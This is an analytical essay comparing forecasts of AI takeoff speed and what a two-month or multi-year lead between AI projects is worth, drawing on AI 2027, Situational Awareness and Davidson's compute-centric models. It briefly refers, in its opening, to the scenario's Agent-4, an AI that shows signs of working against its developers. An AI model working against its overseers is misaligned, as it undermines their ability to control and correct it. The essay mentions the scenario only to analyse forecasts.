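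A constant two-month lag probably understates OpenBrain's lead a little. The difference matters because OpenBrain's managers and the US government must decide in October whether to stop using Agent-4, which shows signs of working against them. A main argument for continuing to use it is that DeepCent is only two months behind. A three-month lag would give them 50% more time to investigate Agent-4 before DeepCent caught up.

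The White House has a plan under which it could take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. This would increase DeepCent's handicap, leaving it with a fifth of OpenBrain's chips. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula, DeepCent would then work at about 53% of OpenBrain's speed if its AI were equally good.

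### Can research really go that fast?

Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, argued in *When Decades Become Days* that a fast takeoff needs several difficult things to happen together. In one way he worked out to reach the scenario's final 2,500-fold speedup, AI would have to choose experiments that were ten times as informative, learn five times as much from each, eliminate bugs that would have wasted half of them, and run each with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. The forecast needs something like all four of these improvements, any one of which would be remarkable.

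Newman's best-known objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a process can speed up when some parts of it stay slow. If 10% of the work cannot go any faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Newman applied this to engineers, who spend much of their time on things other than writing code. He argued that automating 80% of their work would fall far short of making AI research five times as fast, because research also needs chips and data.

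Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this argument treats research as a fixed list of tasks. They imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to a factor of two. But if the chosen experiments are much more informative, the company can learn more than twice as much in the same time.

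The reply is correct, but it works better for the later milestones than for the superhuman coder. A superhuman coder may not have superhuman research taste, so people would still make many of the important choices. The coder's multiplier of 5 also depends on those estimated savings in chips. A superhuman AI researcher, by definition, does every research task 30 times faster than the best human, so human thinking no longer slows research, and the main remaining delay is waiting for experiments.

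Newman first made the argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. A member of the scenario's team replied in the comments that their analysis already accounts for these bottlenecks, but stressed that the team is very uncertain. Newman later wrote in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* that he had misunderstood parts of the model, particularly the superhuman AI researcher. He still found the highest multipliers hard to accept but acknowledged that his intuition could be wrong.

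Chips are the most serious remaining limit. Some critics think computing power for experiments matters far more than the number or quality of researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it matters and lower their multipliers to account for it, but they think these critics overstate its importance. They point to the high pay of top researchers and to their survey, in which respondents expected large differences between the best and median researchers even with the same chips.

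High pay is decent evidence that research taste is valuable within the human range, but it is little evidence of how much better than people AI could become. Lifland told AXRP that the most important thing to measure for forecasting a fast takeoff is how quickly AI improves at research taste, and that almost no public research has studied this.

A tighter chip bottleneck would lower the leader's multiplier, so each month of lag would amount to less research. But a follower with half the chips would also fall behind faster, because its speed would depend more on chips. So even if the critics are right that research won't go 25 times as fast, DeepCent could be in a worse position than it is in the story.

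Newman also doubts that AI can become good at everything without being used outside the laboratory. The self-driving car company Waymo rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, and its idle cars began honking at one another at night. Newman argues that the developers had not foreseen this and learned of it only by using the cars on a large scale. An AI might need similar experience to become superhuman at running a business, and getting that experience takes time however fast the AI thinks.

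Lifland answers that AI will learn broad skills from large coding projects, such as planning and noticing when an approach isn't working, and will then apply them elsewhere. This is plausible for AI research, where companies can run the experiments themselves. It is less convincing for the last step, to superintelligence in every field. If the need for real-world experience limits the speed of progress there, the leader's research multiplier would matter less, and a two-month lead would be much closer to two months of ordinary progress.

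Newman's last objection is that large projects usually take longer than planners expect. The team member who rejected his Amdahl's law argument accepted this one as reasonable. The team's method resembles planning, so they probably have the same bias to correct for.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The scenario's multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026 is difficult to measure, even though it should be the easiest one to check. The obvious method is to compare developers who use AI with others who work without it. In a 2026 interview with Lifland, AXRP host Daniel Filan, who then worked at the AI evaluation organisation METR, said METR could no longer really measure the effect this way because developers didn't want to give up AI. Lifland had hoped to base future forecasts on such measurements.

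The multiplier depends partly on how long experiments take, so even a good measurement of coding speed would not be enough to calculate it. The share of a company's code that AI writes is an even weaker guide, because it doesn't show how long people would have taken to write that code or whether they would have written it at all.

Evidence so far suggests that the scenario was too fast. Progress on its quantitative predictions has been roughly 65% as fast as forecast. Lifland said the original timelines model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding is fully automated, and that the team's newer model has a much smaller speedup. This most directly affects the early multipliers and the arrival date. It doesn't show what would happen once AI could do all the coding.

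Lifland also expects a slower takeoff. His median time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is now about two years, with a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. The AI 2027 scenario takes nine months, though it starts from the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone. If the takeoff in the calculation above lasted two years instead of ten months, with the same multipliers at each milestone, a follower two months behind would have a multiplier of about 15, rather than 9, when the leader reached 25.

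## Situational Awareness: a decade of progress in a year and the value of a longer lead

Aschenbrenner assumes a smaller speedup than *AI 2027*, in which the research multiplier rises from 5 to 2,000 in less than a year. He expects automated researchers to improve algorithms about ten times as fast as people do now, for roughly a year. He argues that a lead of one to three years on the resulting systems would bring military dominance, and that a lead of months might be enough.

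### How he counts progress

Aschenbrenner adds up orders of magnitude of effective compute in the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. The computing power used to train the best models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than tripling. Algorithms had been improving at about the same rate, so after four years a company could train an equally good model with a hundredth of the computing power. His best evidence for the rate of algorithmic improvement comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, when companies still published most of their methods, and the estimate for language models is less certain.

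He also expects large gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or time to reason step by step. He leaves these gains out of the count because they are hard to put on the same scale.

By this count, GPT-4 (2023) had 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2 (2019). Aschenbrenner compared the improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, which he thought could plausibly produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

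### One hundred million researchers

Ten years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary rate comes to five orders of magnitude. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could run, to show that AI could make this much progress in a year.

He assumes a company has the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. The chips could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, this output equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading company in 2024.

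Aschenbrenner's forecast depends much less on the exact number of automated researchers than on how useful extra researchers are when the supply of chips stays the same. He assumes that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times as fast. If the speedup follows a constant power of research effort, a hundredth as many automated researchers would still make progress 4.6 times as fast.

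### What could slow the researchers down

Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of chips for experiments the most important bottleneck, but his main answer is that researchers waste much of the computing power they have. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that most projects could use a third to a tenth of the computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. Automated researchers could also test more ideas on a small scale. The original transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. Every improvement in efficiency would let automated researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

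The savings his colleagues agreed to could account for much of the tenfold speedup, but they are informal guesses about human projects. They don't show that a company could keep finding savings that large after removing the obvious waste.

Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the most compelling counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics not having enough chips. If he is right, adding millions of automated researchers without adding chips might achieve little.

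Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of those academics are comparable to company researchers, that most of them worked on other topics until recently, and that they don't know the companies' unpublished methods. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but didn't improve its algorithms much faster. The reply weakens Bradbury's evidence, because academics might contribute little even if they had plenty of chips. It doesn't establish the tenfold speedup, because nobody has observed what a company does with a million times more researchers and the same hardware.

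Another objection is that new ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner answers with a rough calculation. Algorithms became about 100 times as efficient in four years, while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. Once AI does the research, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would let the same chips run about 100 times as many AI researchers. If the next hundredfold gain needs only ten times as many, progress speeds up.

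This calculation assumes that the researchers' work produced all of the progress. But at the growth rate Aschenbrenner uses, the computing power used for training also grew about a hundredfold in those four years, and the additional experiments this allowed probably led to some of the better algorithms. Without similar growth in chips, the next hundredfold improvement could need much more than ten times the research effort. Aschenbrenner's fallback argument avoids this problem. Even if progress can't keep accelerating by itself, he argues, a single millionfold increase in research effort could still produce several orders of magnitude of improvement before progress slowed.

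Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* supports Aschenbrenner's view that AI can speed up its own development. It describes a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve the algorithms, without more chips. In Forethought's model, this feedback loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Forethought accepts that fixed computing power and long training runs would slow the loop, but finds plausible ways around both.

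Training a new frontier model took months when Aschenbrenner was writing. He suggests that a company could do only one or a few large runs during the explosion, or give up one of its five orders of magnitude to train in days. If it did only a few large runs, a company with a two-month lead might have a model only slightly better than its follower's between runs, and a far better one when a run finished. A rival would then find it hard to judge how far behind it was.

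The last part of a researcher's job may also be the hardest to automate. Aschenbrenner allows for this with a slower timetable, in which AI speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, at least 3 times in 2027–28 and at least 10 times in 2028–29. On that timetable, a two-month lag equals three to four months of ordinary algorithmic progress in the first stage, at least six in the second and at least twenty in the third.

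Aschenbrenner agrees that algorithmic efficiency can't improve by 25 more orders of magnitude, because a company would then need only about ten calculations to train a model as good as GPT-4. He thinks five more are likely because the previous decade produced about that many. The human brain learns from far less data than current models, which is some further evidence that better algorithms exist.

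Kannegieter argued in 2024 that the forecast relied on unproven assumptions about reasoning, training data and reliability. Some of his evidence is out of date, since later models have far exceeded the 43% he cited as the best AI score on the abstract puzzles of the ARC benchmark. His point about reliability is still relevant, because an automated researcher that invents a result and builds on it could waste months of work. That risk is a reason to expect a later start or a smaller speedup, but it doesn't rule out fast progress once companies can catch such errors.

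### Converting a lead into orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's two rates let us calculate what a lead is worth. The table counts only gains from better algorithms and assumes that the follower has the same chips as the leader and repeats the leader's path exactly.

| Lead | Ordinary progress (0.5 orders of magnitude a year) | End of the accelerated year (5 orders of magnitude a year) |
|---|---|---|
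| Two months | 0.08 orders of magnitude, or 1.2 times | 0.83 orders of magnitude, or about 7 times |
| Two years | 1 order of magnitude, or 10 times | 5.5 orders of magnitude, or about 320,000 times |

The last figure covers one accelerated year and the ordinary year before it, because Aschenbrenner argues for only about one year at the accelerated rate. If chips also improved at their usual rate during the lag, the two-month gap at the end would be about 8 times and the two-year gap about 3 million times.

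Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so a sevenfold gap doesn't mean that the leader's AI is seven times as capable. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses exam scores and results from coding and mathematics competitions to estimate that each order of magnitude improves an AI by about one standard deviation of human ability, with large uncertainty. At that rate, two months of accelerated progress would move an AI from the middle of a group of test-takers to ahead of 80% of them. Two years would be 5.5 standard deviations, the difference between an average person and one person in about 50 million, though this extends the estimate far beyond the results it is based on.

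Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. If progress ran at a steady five orders of magnitude a year, this would be plausible for a six-month lead, which would cover half of the intelligence explosion. A two-month lead would cover only a sixth. But he also thinks the explosion might take just a few months. If all five orders of magnitude came in three months, a two-month lead would amount to more than three of them.

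### From better AI to military dominance

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his comparison. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

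Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, which is at least ten years of progress every year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would amount to the 20 to 30 years that the coalition had over Iraq. He says that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was, and that a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", even over a country with nuclear weapons.

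At the same rate, a two-month lead is worth less than two years of military technology, which would rarely decide a war. Aschenbrenner therefore needs a different argument for a lead of months. He suggests that the first superintelligences could win before anyone had modernised an army, by hacking an enemy's forces to shut them down, threatening its leaders with swarms of small drones, or designing biological weapons. A rival that could defend against these few abilities would remove most of the advantage.

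Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues separately that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim about the rate of invention. But an army also has to manufacture new weapons, test them and train people or machines to use them, and the Gulf War coalition had already done all of this by 1991. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would soon design robots and run factories, though he accepts that robotics could add a few years of delay. During those years, a country with a two-year lead would have much better designs but not many more weapons.

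Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for the comparison, because Iraq had none. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent project could find submarines with better sensors, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors. He points to Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99%. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. An attempt to disarm a nuclear power has to work almost perfectly the first time, and the attacker can't rehearse it on the real target. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence might invent something much better than today's defences. But he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

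The rival would also have time to react. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says countries would have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI data centres before the enemy became impossible to catch. The more decisive a two-year lead would be, the more reason the follower has to attack before the two years are over. Kannegieter doesn't examine the military argument in detail, but he warns that leaders who believe in such a race could use the race to justify almost anything.

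### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also values a lead because it gives developers time to make AI safe. He thinks they may need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their computing power to research on controlling AI. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind.

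In ordinary times, a country four months behind its rival would have algorithms about two-thirds as efficient. If the rival was going through an intelligence explosion, the same four months would make the rival's algorithms about 46 times as efficient as the country's. A fast takeoff therefore makes a pause much more damaging for a country with a short lead. It could also make each month more useful, since automated researchers might do ten months of ordinary safety work in one, provided people can trust their results.

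The lead would also be harder to keep. If China stole an automated researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion from the leader's level. Each month the leader then paused would let China make what would ordinarily be ten months of progress. Aschenbrenner says China might also move faster than the United States if it took fewer precautions.

Moving some chips to safety work could delay a project less than a full pause would. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a project with half its chips works at about 76% of its normal speed. Over six months it would lose about a month and a half, so a country two months ahead would still be slightly in front. However, automated researchers run on chips too. If losing half the chips halved the speed of research, the country would lose three months and fall a month behind. Because the lead could survive in the first case, Aschenbrenner's claim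 that a two-month lead leaves no margin at all is a little too strong. But a government would probably not know its lead precisely enough to use up most of it. Even for public models, estimates of the lag between the United States and China differ by several months.

He doesn't expect a treaty to solve this problem. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons and would have gained little by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were enough to win, a country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly restarting its research. This argument depends on his claim that a lead of months would be decisive. If winning took a lead of years, inspectors would have more time to discover cheating and other countries would have more time to respond.

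Aschenbrenner instead proposes that the United States build a clear lead and then offer China a deal that includes a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. Anthropic makes a milder version of this case, arguing that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help the United States work with Chinese experts on safety. Aschenbrenner's deal would require China to accept that it has lost while it may still be able to attack the data centres.

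### How his forecasts have done

Several people have graded *Situational Awareness* since 2025. A June 2025 audit found that effective compute was growing at roughly the rate Aschenbrenner predicted, although individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. It is still too early to judge his forecasts of an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage.

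Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the analysis in a March 2026 review, and Google's Gemini criticised the drafts. A person supplied the prompts and framing. The review is useful as a collection of evidence, but its verdicts deserve less weight than those of an expert who has checked the sources. It initially contained little about China, and its author added a section after a reader pointed this out.

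A reviewer who graded the forecasts in mid-2026, also with substantial help from Claude, gave a "clear miss" to the prediction that open models would fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting advantage. The reviewer put the best open models only three to six months behind, and would reconsider the grade if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models in a row. A commenter thought the grade was too harsh, because open models were still far behind the best private ones and investors clearly believed that private models had a lasting advantage.

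The verdict combines two claims that need separate grades. Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would have a much harder time competing and that the gaps between companies would widen as they stopped publishing their methods. Neither has happened so far, and the leading American companies have been only weeks apart. But in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he also expected American secrets to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless companies improved their security, so a small gap with China is consistent with his warning.

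The small gap is a problem for Aschenbrenner's estimate of what those secrets are worth. He thought that, without leaks, the West's better algorithms might soon be worth as much as having 10 or even 100 times more chips in a cluster. At the ordinary rate of progress he assumes, that is a lead of two to four years. The measured lag of four to eight months corresponds to algorithms only about 1.5 to 2 times as efficient. Chinese companies may have closed the rest of the gap by stealing secrets, copying from American models' outputs, or doing their own research. Better security would prevent only some of this.

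His forecast that China could match American computing power looks weaker. He thought China had a good chance of making suitable chips at scale within a few years and could build power plants faster than the United States. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States still has about 16 times as much AI computing power. Readers who discussed the March review also saw little sign of a national race. They pointed to China's low spending on AI and its government's reluctance to let companies import Nvidia chips, though one of them thought China's increasingly competitive models counted in Aschenbrenner's favour. He had predicted an all-out effort only once China's leaders recognised the importance of advanced AI, so its absence so far doesn't show what they would do during a takeoff.

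## Compute-centric models: what they say about a lead, and what they leave out

Aschenbrenner started from a tenfold speedup and argued that it was plausible. Davidson built a model that calculates the speedup year by year from spending, chips and research. Models like his are called compute-centric because they treat effective compute as the main thing that determines what AI can do. They supply the growth rates a forecaster needs to calculate the capability gap that a lead would produce. But the best-known ones contain a single AI project or a single world economy, so anyone who uses them to predict a winner has to add a rival to the model.

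### From computing power to automated tasks

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) calculates the effective compute of the world's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on computing, the number of calculations each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms.

He then links effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks, by economic value, that AI can do. In his central case, a company using 2020 algorithms would need 10³² calculations to train an AI that could readily do 20% of these tasks, and 10³⁶ to train one that could do them all. "Readily" means that employers could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they prioritized it. Takeoff is the period between these two thresholds, so it covers four orders of magnitude of effective compute.

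The evidence for that distance is weak. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a distance of about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brain size suggest a shorter distance. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points, and one or two orders of magnitude could be enough to cover the whole range. Davidson chose four but considered anything from one to eight plausible.

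He next estimated how fast effective compute would grow if AI gave researchers no help. Companies would at first grow their largest training runs quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to them. Once they could not raise that share, growth would depend on more spending, better chips and better algorithms. Growth would average about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last eight years. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks lengthened this to about 12 years.

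In that simulation, investors "wake up" to AI's value when it can do about 6% of tasks. Spending on chip research then starts to grow by 17% a year and spending on algorithms by 25%. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of all the chip research ever done doubles calculations per dollar about five times, while each doubling of all the research on algorithms doubles their efficiency only 1.25 times. To be cautious, he arrived at the second figure by halving his estimate from image recognition, where researchers can test their progress more easily than they could on human-level AI.

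In Davidson's central case, AI's help with research cuts takeoff from about 12 years to about five. If AI does half the tasks in a research project, people have twice as much time for the other half, so the project gets at least twice as much done. If it can also run huge numbers of AI copies, it might get up to eight times as much done. When AI does a share *x* of the tasks, Davidson's formula puts the speedup between 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) and the cube of that number. Faster research increases effective compute, which allows AI to do more tasks and speeds up research again.

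The median of Davidson's random runs is lower, at three years, partly because he redrew any inputs implying that AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's work. This reduced the typical distance from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also adjusted the results by hand for things the simulation left out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. His own median stayed at three years, but his range was wider than the simulation's. He gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would last more than 20 years.

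These forecasts were made in 2023, and their dates now look too late. Davidson's median year for full automation was 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical summary, gives 2045 and a slightly longer takeoff of 3.6 years. Chips and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating his model with newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

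### Reading a lead off the model

Adding a follower that repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay takes two steps:

gap in orders of magnitude = time lag (in years) × yearly growth of effective compute (in orders of magnitude)

difference in tasks = gap in orders of magnitude × share of tasks gained per order of magnitude

In Davidson's central case, the share of tasks AI can do rises by 80 percentage points as effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude. If the gains are evenly spread, each order of magnitude adds 20 points. Without AI help, effective compute grows by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, so a follower six months behind has a quarter of an order of magnitude less. The share of tasks its AI can do is 5 points lower, for example 45% when the leader's can do 50%.

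The same lag produces a larger gap as AI takes over research. Davidson's report lists how quickly algorithms and chips would be improving at several dates before full automation. The first three columns below show his medians, and the last two convert them into a gap for a follower six months behind. The conversion leaves out growth in spending and adds medians from different runs, so the totals are approximate.

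| Years before full automation | Algorithms double in efficiency every | Calculations per dollar double every | Combined growth, in orders of magnitude a year | Gap from a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 0.2 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 0.24 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 2.5 | 18 times |

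Two years before full automation, the gap is worth about 5 percentage points in the share of tasks automated. A year later, it is worth about 17 points if the leader's growth rate rose by a steady percentage. In that case, the leader's effective compute grew by an average of about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year over the lag, leaving it with about 7 times the follower's. Ignoring this acceleration would put the gap at 25 points.

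Suppose the leader's AI can do 50% of research tasks and the follower's can do 33%, a gap of 17 points. By Davidson's formula for research speed, the leader gets 2 to 8 times as much research done as it would without AI, and the follower gets 1.5 to 3.3 times as much done. The leader therefore does research 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast as the follower, even if they have the same staff and chips.

Three of the assumptions behind this example can change its result a lot. The most important is how much effective compute must increase to go from 20% to 100% of tasks. The example assumes four orders of magnitude, which puts a follower with a quarter of an order of magnitude less effective compute 5 percentage points behind. The gap would be 20 points if the increase were one order of magnitude, and 2.5 points if it were eight.

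The even spread of tasks is a simplification too. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls his method for filling in the intermediate percentages "pretty hacky". In one illustration he gives, AI needs 10³¹ calculations for 20% of tasks, 10³⁴ for 50% and 10³⁶ for all of them. With those numbers, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points early in takeoff and 25 late in it, so a steady gap in effective compute would matter more towards the end.

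The growth rate also combines progress that the leader can keep to itself with progress that anyone can buy. If two American companies buy chips from the same supplier, better chips help both at the same time and add nothing to the gap between them. In the last row of the table, algorithms account for 1.5 of the 2.5 orders of magnitude, so counting only algorithms reduces the gap from 17 points to about 10. The 17-point gap better fits a case where the competitor is a Chinese company that can't buy the best chips because of export controls.

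The share of tasks automated stops being a useful measure once both projects have automated everything. Both would then score 100%, even though the leader might have algorithms many times as efficient as the follower's and be able to run far more copies of its AI. After that point, a forecaster has to go back to comparing projects by effective compute or research speed.

### When progress accelerates by itself

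The AI Futures Project published its newer model in December 2025 to forecast when AI research would be fully automated and what would follow. The model covers a single AI project, whose progress towards automated coding follows the trend METR has measured in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. AI then acquires research taste until it matches the best human researcher and people are no longer needed. In the final stage, AI keeps improving itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

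Some simulations of that final stage reach superintelligence within months, while in others progress fades until the project gets more chips. The two biggest influences on the outcome are how quickly ideas become harder to find as research advances and how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments.

Two numbers are enough to describe this contest:

- *m* is the number of orders of magnitude by which research effort rises when algorithms become ten times as efficient.
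- β (beta) is the number of orders of magnitude by which the total amount of research must grow to make algorithms ten times as efficient again.

Each tenfold improvement needs 10 to the power β times as much research as the one before it, but the project now does research 10 to the power *m* times as fast. Each improvement therefore takes 10 to the power (β − *m*) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *m* is larger than β and slows down if β is larger.

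The table below shows how this changes the efficiency gap that a fixed lag produces. In each case the leader's first tenfold improvement takes six months, and the follower repeats the leader's path two months later. In the accelerating case *m* exceeds β by 0.3, so each tenfold improvement takes half as long as the one before. In the slowing case β exceeds *m* by 0.3, so each takes twice as long. Each entry is the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the follower's.

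| Leader's algorithms have improved by | Accelerating | Steady (*m* = β) | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | 17 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

A two-month lead can become a large capability advantage if the leader's improvements are speeding up, or almost no advantage if they are slowing down, even though the follower stays two months behind. A government that measured the lag between two projects perfectly would still need to know whether the leader's improvements were coming faster or slower than before to tell which situation it was in.

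Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report* contains a simpler version of the same condition. There, algorithms that are twice as efficient let a project run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *m* is 1. His estimate that each doubling of research doubles efficiency 1.25 times makes β 0.8. Progress then accelerates, and each tenfold improvement takes about 63% as long as the previous one. But his simulations allow the 1.25 to be anything from 0.8 to 5. At the low end of that range, β is 1.25, and each tenfold improvement takes nearly 1.8 times as long as the previous one. The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether a fixed lag would produce a widening or a narrowing gap.

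With Eli Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecasts, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, making them and running the rest of the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo considers the model the best existing one of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts it less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will start.

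### How fast and how far

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* includes a rough estimate of how fast algorithms would improve once AI could do all the research. He supposes that 20,000 good researchers currently double the efficiency of algorithms every two years, which is 40,000 person-years of work. He expects a doubling to need 100 times as much work, or 4 million person-years, by the time AI can replace them. A company that had just trained such an AI could run about 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of the chips it used for training.

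Dividing 4 million by 100 million gives about two weeks for the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency, though Davidson estimates about a month. A two-month lag would equal two doublings at his pace and about four at the two-week pace, so the leader's algorithms would be between 4 and 16 times as efficient as the follower's. Davidson expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down.

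Taken literally, the accelerating equations make algorithms infinitely efficient after a finite time, but Davidson accepts that returns would fall well before then. The room left for improvement at the start of takeoff limits how large a gap can become. If algorithms can only become another 100 times as efficient, a leader's algorithms can never be more than 100 times as efficient as those of a rival that was level with it when takeoff began. If the limit is a million times, a fast enough leader could get much further ahead before it slowed down.

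In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate both speed and size for Forethought. To judge whether progress would accelerate, they relied mainly on trends in how much computing power AI needs to reach a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project prefers to estimate research taste directly, because it expects better taste to drive most of an explosion. The advantage of using the trends is that researchers have measured them, but taste is closer to the ability the forecast depends on.

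Davidson and Houlden estimated the limits by asking people how far AI could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the answers. The resulting estimate is especially speculative. When a reader objected that the range in their simulations was too narrow, one of them agreed that the criticism was fair and said a much wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should also make a very large capability gap more likely, since a short lead can grow into one only if AI has enough room to improve.

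### Do experiments need too many chips?

The calculation with 100 million AI researchers assumes that only the number of workers limits research. But without extra chips for experiments, most of those researchers could end up waiting to run them.

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. Let *s* be the share of research that currently depends on computing power for experiments, and let *k* measure how much a shortage of one input holds back the whole. With unlimited researchers and no new chips, the greatest possible speedup is:

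maximum speedup = (1 ÷ *s*) to the power (1 ÷ *k*)

Suppose *s* is 30%. If *k* is 0.5, Davidson's best guess for tasks in general, research can become at most 11 times as fast. If *k* is 0.2, the limit is about 410 times. A follower two months behind would therefore trail by less than two human-only years if *k* is 0.5, but by up to 68 if *k* is 0.2.

These two cases are very hard to tell apart by asking researchers about their current work. Under the same formula, a researcher with a tenth of the usual chips would work at 37% of normal speed if *k* is 0.5 and at 45% if it is 0.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 40%, based on an informal poll. The poll is far too rough to separate 37% from 45%, yet that difference determines whether the limit is 11 or 410. The effect of losing most of their chips is also a poor guide to what would happen with a million times as many researchers.

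Forecasters who expect chips to be a serious obstacle can cite the simulations by the AI Futures Project in which the intelligence explosion fades. In its model, faster coding helps less and less as a lab runs short of chips for experiments, so only better research taste can keep progress accelerating. James Bradbury's argument about academics without enough chips supports the same view.

Lifland expects a project with plenty of AI workers to shift towards research that needs less computing power. His model doesn't include this shift, which is one reason he expects a faster takeoff than the simulations show. In 2023, Davidson thought it more likely than not that algorithmic progress would keep accelerating until the total output of AI workers had grown by several orders of magnitude. He listed expensive experiments and months-long training runs among the things that could prevent this.

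Davidson also made what he called a "wild guess" that unlimited AI workers could make chip research about 100 times as fast with no extra laboratory equipment, which is the scarce input in that field. That falls between the two limits calculated above, but algorithm research may depend more or less on experiments than chip research does on equipment.

A fast intelligence explosion remains plausible on this evidence, but nobody has measured how much faster research would go with almost unlimited AI workers and a fixed number of chips. Forecasts that convert a two-month lead into decades of research depend on it going hundreds of times faster.

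### Who is in the models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI's effects on the world economy. The first part converts investment into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into automated tasks, and the third calculates how automation changes output. Some of the extra output then pays for more chips and research. According to the AI Futures Project, AI reaches human level in 2034 with GATE's median inputs.

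*GATE* differs from Davidson's model mainly in how investment grows. Davidson assumed growth rates for spending before and after investors "wake up". In *GATE*, a single imaginary planner chooses how much the world invests to maximize the value of people's total consumption over time. Building chips and factories quickly costs the planner extra, which matters for a race because a country that decides late to match a leader's hardware can't do so at once, however much it is willing to spend.

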